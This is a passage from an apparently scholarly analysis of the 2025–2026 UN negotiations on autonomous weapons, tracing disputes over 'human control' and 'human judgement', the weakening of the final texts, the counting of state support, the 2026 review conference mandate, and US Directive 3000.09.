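The chair's next sentence restored much of what the new order had removed by stating that human beings exercise such control, directly or indirectly. Greece's delegate preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because of this sentence. Canada's delegate accepted the new wording provided the text kept people's role in deciding how much control an attack needs. Panama's delegate also preferred the original paragraph but could support the new one with Ireland's proposed changes. Denmark and Bulgaria made similar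 concessions, and Bulgaria insisted on keeping the second sentence.

Some delegations' preferred word order did not follow from how they understood judgement and control. Pakistan and Sri Lanka argued that judgement should come first because people decide what the law requires before they give effect to it. Japan's delegate agreed that judgement precedes control but supported putting control first. China's delegate asked to put judgement first again, despite holding that judgement is part of control, which might seem a reason to put control first. The dispute was still about meaning, but word order had also become a sign of how much a government thought it was giving up.

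### When a judgement goes out of date

Delegates also disagreed over whether a judgement made before activation is enough. The chair's text would allow people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that the weapon's use would comply with the law.

Pakistan's delegate said this made the determination a substitute for control. A commander could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful, even if people could do little or nothing about the weapon afterwards. Norway's delegate had the same worry and pointed to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires constant care to spare civilians, so people may have to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

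Israel's delegate objected to the same words because he thought they might require a human determination for each use, which he said the law does not require. Israel proposed keeping only the outcome, that the use of the weapon will comply with the law, without prescribing how anyone determines this.

Ireland proposed an alternative in which people would have to make the necessary judgements and remain able to act on them "throughout the operation of the system", but would not need constant direct control. Singapore's delegate replied that in air defence, when a missile is seconds away, a person is unlikely to understand the situation in time to intervene meaningfully, so a duty to intervene throughout the operation would be impossible to carry out. Singapore also thought such a duty would contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland's delegate added that every weapon reaches a point after which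 nobody can abort the attack.

Norway replied that Singapore had misread the proposal. Norway said the proposal required somebody to be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, not to be able to intervene at every moment. It offered to make this explicit by referring to reassessment when circumstances change.

Singapore's example is convincing for a gun that fires at incoming missiles, but much less so for a weapon that searches a valley for half an hour, because a commander may have time to learn something new and act on it. A text could treat the two weapons differently by requiring the ability to intervene wherever time and technology permit. The American delegation suggested a similar measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor and intervene, "to the extent feasible".

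Feasibility leaves another gap, because a ministry can make intervention infeasible by buying a weapon without a radio link. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander can act carefully and still have no way to stop the weapon. Pakistan held that people must keep enough capacity to carry out their judgement. It read the wording it attributed to the United States as requiring only that personnel act carefully with whatever capacity they have.

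### The measures beneath the phrase

The chair's suggestions listed four kinds of measures for exercising control and judgement. These measures would affect weapons and orders more than the phrase itself would, and delegations tried to change all four.

| Measure on 1 September | Proposals to tighten or preserve it | Proposals to loosen or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon within a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal duties | Austria: address the risk of harm to civilians | Israel: remove the legal and ethical assessment. China: remove the detail after "in particular" |
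| Limit the types of targets, duration, area and scale of operation | ICRC: allow only targets that are military by nature. Nigeria and Norway: also limit the number of engagements | China: keep only the types of targets. Israel: present the limits as examples |
| Let mission parameters change substantially only if a human makes or authorises the change | Belgium: require a human who is operating the system | Israel: rule out only changes that would violate IHL |
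| Be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in a timely manner | Sri Lanka: require real-time control | United States: require this where feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose. China: build in the capability "as needed" |

Belgium's amendment was intended to keep the decision to authorise a change with the people conducting the attack. If any human may authorise one, a weapon could propose a new mission to somebody at the manufacturer, who could approve it without taking part in the operation.

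The chair removed the limit on the number of engagements from his suggestions. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway asked for it back, while Denmark welcomed its removal. The list already included scale, but Norway's delegate explained that a limit on the number of engagements is more practical for a commander, because the weapon must stop after a certain number of strikes until somebody authorises it again.

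China's position was hard to classify as strict or lenient. It called human control a core element and supported the stronger-sounding word order, but it found limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive. It also feared that the rule on mission parameters would require constant human control. Counting only governments' preferred phrases would place China close to Pakistan, although the two wanted very different things from the list of requirements under that wording.

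The American position was also mixed. The United States objected to the rule on mission parameters and wanted to qualify the text on deactivation. But the American delegate said the chair's draft was too weak in requiring only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, because the law requires them to limit those effects as necessary. He said three things are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit harm to civilians. These would be requirements, though each commander would still decide how thorough an assessment the circumstances allow.

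Delegations also disagreed over whether the list as a whole was compulsory. The ICRC said every autonomous weapon needs all the measures, even if the details vary. It argued that the measures are so general that making them optional would leave them meaningless, and pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. Australia could not accept wording that required the measures in all circumstances. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted them introduced with "can include, where appropriate".

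Norway's delegate praised the chair for an opening line that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan could accept it for the same reason, and its delegate said that if the text could not make the measures mandatory, it should not make them optional either. The line was good diplomacy because both camps could accept it, but it would not settle whether a military lawyer should approve a weapon that lacked one of the measures.

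### What disappeared in the last two days

On Tuesday, 1 September, the chair told delegates that they were not in a very comfortable position. He moved much of the bargaining over the human role into informal evening consultations, so the formal meetings reveal more about the outcome than about how delegates reached it.

On Thursday the chair circulated a revised draft without the former paragraph 34, a provision against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. The December 2025 version of the paragraph had begun "States shall refrain". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty, and that "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He therefore removed the whole paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil,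 Cuba, New Zealand and Chile said that day that they regretted the removal.

He also kept several of the contested measures. He gave the chain of command its own subparagraph and kept the rest of the original subparagraph. He replaced "substantially" in the rule on mission parameters with a form of "material", which he considered less ambiguous. South Korea's delegate said that the group had reached its destination. Norway's delegate called the draft "a razor-thin landing zone" and warned that anything weaker would be hard to accept, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon.

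The text became weaker. On Friday, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. The chair proposed that the meeting "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention that lets a conference run past its deadline. The meeting's report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

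Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what was removed from the text and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The final version has no references to design and development or to ethical considerations. It also drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which concern whether people can foresee what a weapon will do, depend on it, understand its output and reconstruct its actions afterwards. Peru's delegate was still praising the provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability on Thursday afternoon, so they were removed in the last day and a half.

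Human Rights Watch also says that the report narrows the applicable law from all international law to IHL alone. This claim seems too strong for the passage on control. The chair's summary refers to international law applicable in armed conflict. The United States had suggested this wording, which resembles the convention's preamble, and Norway's delegate had understood it to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. The change still narrows the text, but governments can continue to argue about how far.

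Three weeks later, *The Washington Post* reported that American and Russian negotiators had removed safeguards from the text. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) says that the newspaper relied on three unnamed sources and on documents it had seen. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) adds that Moscow and Washington worked together on the last day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), one of the deleted safeguards required people to review targets selected by AI.

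Public statements support much of this account. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had proposed partly fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. The claim about reviewing targets needs more caution, because the closest provision in the drafts debated that week, on the human assessment of legal duties within the chain of command, did not clearly require anyone to look at each target. Not all the American objections were new. The United States had criticised the rule on mission parameters in open session on Tuesday, and said it had also done so before the session.

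The available evidence therefore better supports the view that both governments applied pressure late than that they planned it together. Two states that dislike the same paragraph can each refuse it without coordinating, and under consensus either refusal would have been enough to block it.

### What Türkiye put on the record

Türkiye's delegate had prepared a statement to read when the group adopted the report. Because there would be no chance then, the delegate read it on Friday before the chair suspended the meeting, and the chair agreed to record it. According to the United Nations transcript, the statement went well beyond denying that references to control and human judgement create a new legal standard.

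Several paragraphs of the text use the word "must". Türkiye said this wording reflects existing obligations and binds each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it denied that accepting the text meant recognising these rules as customary law, which can bind states regardless of the treaties they have joined. The United States and Israel are not parties either. Norway had relied on Article 57 of the protocol to argue that people must reassess an attack as circumstances change. That argument is harder to make against the governments whose practice matters most, because they have not joined the protocol, though they may still have a similar duty under customary law.

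Türkiye also interpreted the measure on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person has already authorised, including to protect itself and to navigate. This is a reasonable reading of a rule about changing parameters, but the weapon's freedom depends on how broad the authorised parameters are. If an officer authorises a drone to attack anything that threatens it within 50 kilometres, the drone could strike many targets without any change to its mission parameters.

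Finally, the statement protected research and industry by providing that nothing in the report would require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. An outside inspector would therefore struggle to use the report to demand the information needed to check a government's claims about control.

Such a statement cannot change the report or bind other governments, but Türkiye can cite it if anyone later treats the paragraphs as evidence of what Türkiye accepted. In Callon's terms, Türkiye was recruited only partially at best, because it accepted the common wording but refused most of the role that other governments wanted to attach to it.

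### Is the word settled, or its meaning?

Every version in the table since November 2024 contains both "control" and "judgement", although their order changed twice and the adjective "context-appropriate" was added and later removed. Governments that had accepted only "interaction" in 2019 now accept "control" in a consensus text. This is a real change, even if the word comes before "human judgement" rather than directly after "human".

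The phrase adopted in the report has not replaced the alternatives elsewhere, and people went back to their own wording almost at once. Human Rights Watch summarised the outcome as an affirmation that compliance requires "human control and judgment", adding "human" before "control" as it had asked delegates to do. Russia's delegate spoke of human control over the functioning of weapons at the preparatory meeting. On 18 November the ICRC was still calling on states to preserve "meaningful human control".

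Its meaning is less settled, but delegations broadly accept that people need not directly control a weapon at every moment. They also accept that people must judge whether its use will be lawful, although they disagree about whether that requires a separate decision for each attack. These points rule out both a duty to approve every strike and leaving legal responsibility to the machine, but they do not settle the cases in between.

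Suppose that 15 minutes into the half-hour search of the valley, the commander learns that soldiers have reopened the road and that a bus is approaching. The weapon has no radio link, because the army bought a cheaper model. Under Ireland's proposal, this would be a loss of control, because nobody can act on the new judgement. The American proposal would require the commander to intervene only if that were feasible, which it is not here. Israel's delegate would ask whether the measures taken before launch were enough to make the attack lawful. Britain's delegate would ask a similar question about the army's wider system of controls, including the decision to buy the weapon.

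Ukraine's delegate had told the session that "an absence of a definition can be a deliberate strategy", provided that states chose it knowingly. Ukraine wanted the text to keep at least the requirement that people use an attack's anticipated effects to determine that it will comply with the law. He warned that without such a criterion, some actors could use the lack of a definition to act against the letter and spirit of that law.

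## Votes, joint statements and the claim to speak for others

A government that cannot get consensus on its wording can still show how many others agree with it. In Geneva, one delegate reads out a statement on behalf of dozens of governments, campaigners count supporters, and humanitarian organisations speak for people who will never attend the talks. Callon calls this step mobilisation.

### What each count measures

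In September 2025, Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number of governments that had taken this position at 76. Automated Decision Research is the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, so it has an interest in a higher count, but it lists the countries and explains how it counts them.

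Other totals measure different kinds of support. In October 2026, 163 governments voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The same month, 50 countries, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, asked for a strict negotiating mandate, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Halfway through the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots published its own total in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that about a dozen governments wanted a protocol within a year.

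| Governments | When | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | October 2026 | Voted for a General Assembly committee's resolution |
| 130 | Up to September 2026 | Expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point |
| 98 | November 2026 | Supported, or were open to, negotiating a binding instrument |
| 42, later 76 | September 2025 to September 2026 | Called the GGE's draft a basis for negotiations |
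| 50 | October 2026 | Asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 |
| About 12 | November 2026 | Backed a one-year deadline |

Support shrinks as the request becomes more specific. The totals also come from different groups of countries. The convention has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 governments that voted for the resolution are outside it and have no say in what its parties decide. A First Committee vote is easy to verify because the UN records it, but it commits a government to little because the resolution isn't binding. At least 33 of the 163 were not on Automated Decision Research's list of treaty supporters a month earlier.

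The figure of 76 is a running total, so a government that expressed support once in 2025 still counts a year later. The total was 46 at the end of 2025. In March 2026, 41 countries expressed support, 26 of them for the first time, and four more joined in September. A group's statement also counts for its members, and the African parties to the convention made one in March, which probably explains much of that month's increase. Six of the 76 countries are not parties to the convention. The other 70 make up 55 percent of its parties.

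These governments had endorsed drafts under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026. The GGE then spent its last week removing provisions that many of them wanted. The total therefore measures support for a stronger text than the one the group adopted. That support probably survived, because Brazil, New Zealand and Norway told the preparatory meeting a week later that the weaker text was still an adequate basis for negotiations.

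The campaign's count of 98 states is broader than its headline suggests. The headline says that 98 states "support" a binding instrument, while Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same tally as states that support one or are open to negotiating one. The difference matters for a government like France, which said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever everyone could accept. Journalists rounded the figure differently. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swissinfo passage that refers to nearly 100 countries, while the Guardian wrote of more than 100, according to Bot Mutiny.

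Most supporters say little in the meetings. By the last morning of the GGE's final session, 53 governments had spoken in their own name, and only Russia, the United States and South Korea had done so ten times or more. Among the 26 countries that spoke most in March, Automated Decision Research found 13 in favour of a binding instrument, eight that did not support one and five that had not declared a position. The treaty's supporters therefore make up a much smaller share of the governments that argue over wording than they do of the totals. A small mission may lack the staff to follow every paragraph, and signing Brazil's statement is a sensible use of its time, but the signature gives little idea of what that mission would insist on in a negotiation.

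### Speaking for regions, civilians and humanity

Regional declarations let small foreign ministries take a position together. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding instrument in a declaration adopted in Belén, Costa Rica, in 2023, and West African governments did the same in Freetown in 2024. At the GGE's final session, the African parties called the draft "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". Such statements show what a region's governments can agree on, but not how far each government would go to achieve it.

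Campaigners and the ICRC speak for people who have no delegation. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act at the review conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". In August, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC renewed a joint appeal for binding rules. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) covered the appeal under the words "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Three days after the review conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

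Nobody elected the ICRC or the campaigners to speak for others, and civilians in war zones cannot dismiss them. The ICRC has a stronger claim because it has a mandate to promote the law of war and a role under the convention's rules of procedure. Campaigners have to rely on their arguments. No one can check either group's claim to speak for humanity as a whole, and a government that disagrees can say that it represents part of humanity too.

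Claims about civilians are easier to test, and both sides make them. When Russia's delegate spoke of the weapons' advantages under IHL, he was in effect also speaking for civilians and promising them less harm. Records of what such weapons hit would help show whether he or Human Rights Watch is right, but a count of governments would not.

### What governments brought to the review conference

The GGE's mandate ended in 2026, so the parties had to decide at their review conference on 16–20 November whether and how to continue. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper with options ranging from extending the existing discussions to negotiating a protocol. The 50 countries led by Ireland wanted an expert group to meet three times in 2027 and send a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed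 a binding treaty within one year.

Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, had asked in September for a mandate bold enough to make substantive progress and balanced enough to attract the broadest possible support. Those aims conflicted once the text was on the screen.

According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, the United States had proposed a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law to these weapons. The American delegate said these exchanges would inform "the elaboration of an instrument". Governments that did not want to negotiate later found the verb "elaborate" useful.

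The conference began with an argument about who could speak. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reports that, on the eve of the meeting, diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, take the floor. The dispute disrupted the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and Løvold writes that Russia blocked the agenda.

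The objection threatened a central part of mobilisation. If the European Union had been silenced, its members would have lost little more than a joint statement, because they could still speak for themselves. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots have no such substitute. If they cannot take the floor, they need a friendly government to make their case, which then becomes that government's position and open to bargaining.

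### How the mandate shrank overnight

A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had the backing of a clear majority early in the week. Løvold describes what happened to it:

- By Thursday evening, its operative parts were all in square brackets. Somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
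- On Friday afternoon, the text referred to a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night, this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the parties were looking at a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
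- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told each other in the corridors. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Other reports confirm the outcome and name both Russia and the United States as opponents of a treaty mandate, but in Løvold's account it was Russia that refused the word "negotiate" at the end. Nobody can tell whether the United States would have accepted it, because under a consensus rule, once one government objects, others that agree can stay silent.

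The conference gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. According to Jurist, the group will also recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any single government can therefore block the text in the GGE or its legal form when the parties meet.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the outcome could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

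The objectors did give something up, although the Swiss description is too generous. In September, Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". The group now has to draft an instrument, whereas its last mandate covered only elements of one. Russia accepted a role in writing the text but kept the right to reject it, which in Callon's terms is a weak form of recruitment. The United States had wanted several years and no commitment to a treaty, and it got most of that.

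### Why seventy parties could not outvote two

Seventy parties would win a vote by 70 to 58 even if all the other parties opposed them, but under consensus any one of those 58 can block a decision.

The rule also favours whoever is happier with no result. Without a new mandate the GGE would have ceased to exist, and that would have hurt governments that want new rules much more than those that think existing rules are adequate. So the majority kept conceding as the night went on. The paper setting out its position had not been discussed at the annual meeting in November 2025. By Automated Decision Research's count, 44 states had submitted it, but Reaching Critical Will recorded that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

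The states that refused also stood to lose if the conference collapsed. Russia called the convention the best possible platform for the subject and said that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. India warned against parallel mandates and parallel rules. A collapse would have given the majority a good reason to move the discussion elsewhere, which may be why Russia accepted a mandate to draft an instrument at all.

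### The case against a treaty now

Russia mainly argues that existing law is enough. On that view, a new prohibition would either repeat the law or forbid something the law allows. Russia has also argued in a working paper that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

India does not want a future framework to impede legitimate research or stigmatise a technology, and it said that governments "inhabit different security realities". A country with a hostile neighbour may see a limit on its air defences very differently from a country without one. The American delegate said that the GGE had run out of time to settle how existing rules apply to these weapons, or when an army must review a modified system again.

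Singapore, which did not rule out a treaty, made the most persuasive argument for waiting. Its delegate called a binding instrument the gold standard, but said a premature one would not meet that standard. It would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities to develop and use the weapons stayed out.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. New Zealand argued for durable, binding common obligations, and the Philippines' delegate objected to treating the subject as a matter mainly for the great military powers.

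The majority also rejected the idea that governments must resolve their differences before negotiations begin. Mexico's delegate said the remaining disagreements proved that governments had identified what needed regulating. Norway proposed settling technical questions in expert meetings alongside the negotiations, as the parties had done in the early 2000s for explosive remnants of war, the unexploded munitions left behind after fighting. The ICRC's delegate was less patient and said the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

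Nobody in Geneva disputes that existing law applies, but that does not show it is clear enough to use. The United States undermined that stronger claim when it asked for years of further work on how IHL applies to these weapons, because a commander needs the answer before launch. But clarifying the law does not require a treaty. A detailed, non-binding text could help military lawyers a good deal, and the main developers would be more likely to accept it. The case for binding rules is strongest where governments want to forbid something the law arguably permits, such as weapons that target people, which the ICRC has proposed banning, because clarifying the law would not be enough.

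### Would the General Assembly do better?

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue legal rules on these weapons "elsewhere". The obvious place is the General Assembly, which can launch negotiations by a vote and includes the countries that never joined the convention. In October, 163 governments voted for a resolution there.

Panama suggested looking first at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of parties have a conference convened on a new protocol. Seventy parties would be enough. But states have to adopt such a protocol the same way they adopted the convention in 1980, by consensus, so any one of them could still block it.

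Leaving the convention would also divide the majority. South Africa wants a clear negotiating mandate, but it cautioned that moving the talks elsewhere would split them across several forums and could deepen the disagreement. Germany signed the Irish-led call and still described the convention as the right place for the subject. Brazil also prefers to stay, though its delegate said the objective "cannot be indefinitely postponed". A government can vote for a resolution in New York and then decline to join a negotiation that its allies are boycotting, so the move might attract at most 163 governments at first, and probably far fewer.

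Earlier treaties give mixed evidence on whether states later join a treaty they did not vote for. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where 154 states voted for it within days. China abstained but joined seven years later. In 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons after negotiations that the Assembly had launched, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

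The nuclear treaty looks like the closer precedent for Russia and the United States, since both are building autonomous weapons and neither wants a binding limit. Singapore's objection would then hold for the two governments whose restraint would matter most, but it is less persuasive for the many others that buy, export or develop these weapons on a smaller scale. If France, Germany and South Korea joined a treaty, their armies and manufacturers would have to follow it, and companies selling to them would have to build weapons that met its terms. Without those three countries, the treaty would mostly bind governments that have few such weapons to give up.

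The new mandate gives these governments until 2028 to choose. The delay helps those that sincerely want to see whether Russia and the United States will accept binding rules, but it helps those two countries just as much if they won't. Meanwhile, both can keep buying and fielding the weapons, and a ban becomes more expensive for them with each new system.

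## Rival terms: human judgement, responsible AI and human responsibility

The US armed forces buy and field autonomous weapons under a Defense Department rule, Directive 3000.09, that centres on human judgement rather than control. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive on 21 November 2012, a year before governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Legislators and AI companies have since borrowed from it, so a government that dislikes the phrase "human control" has an alternative to offer.

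### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense kept the phrase in the current published version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "will" had replaced "shall", which a Pentagon official attributed to the department's style guide. Human Rights Watch also objected that neither version makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides.

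The second part of that objection is only half right, because the directive names the people who decide on the most contentious weapons. Before formal development, such a weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they must verify that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement when they plan an attack and use the weapon;
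- the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area they intend, or else stop or ask an operator for more input;
- the design and the planned way of using the weapon take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review, and the developers have plans for realistic tests.

Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official as one of the three reviewers. The three officials now need more than plans. They need evidence that trained operators can exercise judgement with the actual interface, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review.

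The directive exempts many weapons from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and supervised guns that protect crewed ships from incoming missiles, such as the Phalanx. It does not cover mines or systems that are not weapons, which leaves out most targeting software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike them should count as a weapon system in its own right.

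The weapon that searches a valley for rocket launchers would need both approvals. It is not semi-autonomous, because an operator has chosen only a type of target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticises the department for not clearly explaining how narrow a "specific target group" must be. The directive's glossary is clearer than the article suggests, since it rules out a general class or type of target. But it does not resolve the article's main example, in which a brigade launches drones at a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for each tank as a member of the group the operator selected.

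The officials could approve the valley weapon even without a radio link, provided they were satisfied that it would stay within its area and time limits and that the commander had enough information before launch. The AI principles attached to the directive call for an ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but an automatic cut-off might be enough for that. If a bus approached on a reopened road, the weapon would be behaving as intended, and nobody could stop it. People can finish exercising judgement before launch, whereas control, on most readings, requires them to keep some influence after launch.

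The 2023 revision changed the procedure more than the policy. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Congress has since addressed notification of waivers for urgent military need in the defence law for fiscal 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). If the notifications become public, they will show whether officials use the waiver only in exceptional cases.

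### Why American officials prefer "judgment"

The U.S. government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE, explains that the American wording reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting. The government's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists a use of autonomy in which the weapon selects and engages specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating it. The Harpy is designed to do this, so a duty to control the selection of each target would forbid it.

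The United States also objects on legal grounds. In 2025 its delegation told the GGE that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, as Reaching Critical Will recorded. The delegation opposed combining judgement and control "in a single package" because states understand the terms differently. It preferred to spell out what existing law requires and which measures help armies comply. At the March 2026 session it again refused fixed thresholds, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

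The complaint about ambiguity applies equally to the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no agreed definition either. In 2016 the US mission to the UN defended this vagueness by arguing that the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. That position is reasonable within the Pentagon, where a review can settle what the phrase means for a particular weapon. A foreign government that borrows only the phrase gets the same flexibility but has no such review to settle its meaning.

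DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon has less to fear from the term "meaningful human control" than it supposes, because it already applies such a standard in effect, though in a disjointed form. He thinks it should adopt the standard openly for targeting. He would also stop talking about loops, since a person's place in, on or out of the loop depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but only on the loop if it means keeping a distance from the car in front. An officer who sends out a group of drones could likewise be in, on or out of the loop.

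If DiNapoli is right, the Pentagon could accept the word "control" without changing much of what it does, and it resists mainly because of who would get to interpret the word. That is plausible, but his version of the standard allows people to exercise control by various means and at various stages of development and use. Article 36 asked for control over each individual attack, a standard the Pentagon does not already apply.

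### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment". It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, without specifying that a person must do either. Commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but the same passage describes their obligations in terms of free speech, privacy and civil liberties, not the choice of targets.

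Opponents of a hasty rewrite have used the existing phrase as a baseline. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would offset the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement (Gallego (2026)). Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 text, was less worried about the rewrite. He expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but wanted Congress to put the central role of humans into law.

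A Pentagon official defended current practice in different terms, telling the Washington news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", and that responsibility rests with that operator and the chain of command (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is hard to reconcile with the directive, which also provides for weapons with the human out of the loop. Readers of the statement could easily conclude that American policy requires a person to approve every strike, which it does not.

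Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control, and to keep records of how they select targets. Most campaigners would recognise these as forms of control. American officials chose "judgment" partly to avoid such requirements, but senators still added them when they tried to spell out what judgement needs.

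However, the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, so the draft is not a victory for campaigners. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final law.

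### Responsible AI

"Responsible AI" covers software for maintenance, logistics and intelligence as well as weapons. It concerns how an organisation develops and uses AI more than what happens in a particular attack. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.

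NATO adopted six similar principles in October 2021. Their wording on the human role, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, combines "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with "clear human responsibility". The word "human" here describes the responsibility, whereas in Directive 3000.09 it describes the judgement. Britain uses several terms. One Ministry of Defence rulebook requires "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement".

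The United States took similar ideas to other governments in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. The declaration is non-binding, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. It calls for a responsible human chain of command and appropriate care by personnel. It also calls for training that helps people avoid trusting a system's output too readily, which addresses the problem of an operator approving a strike within a second.

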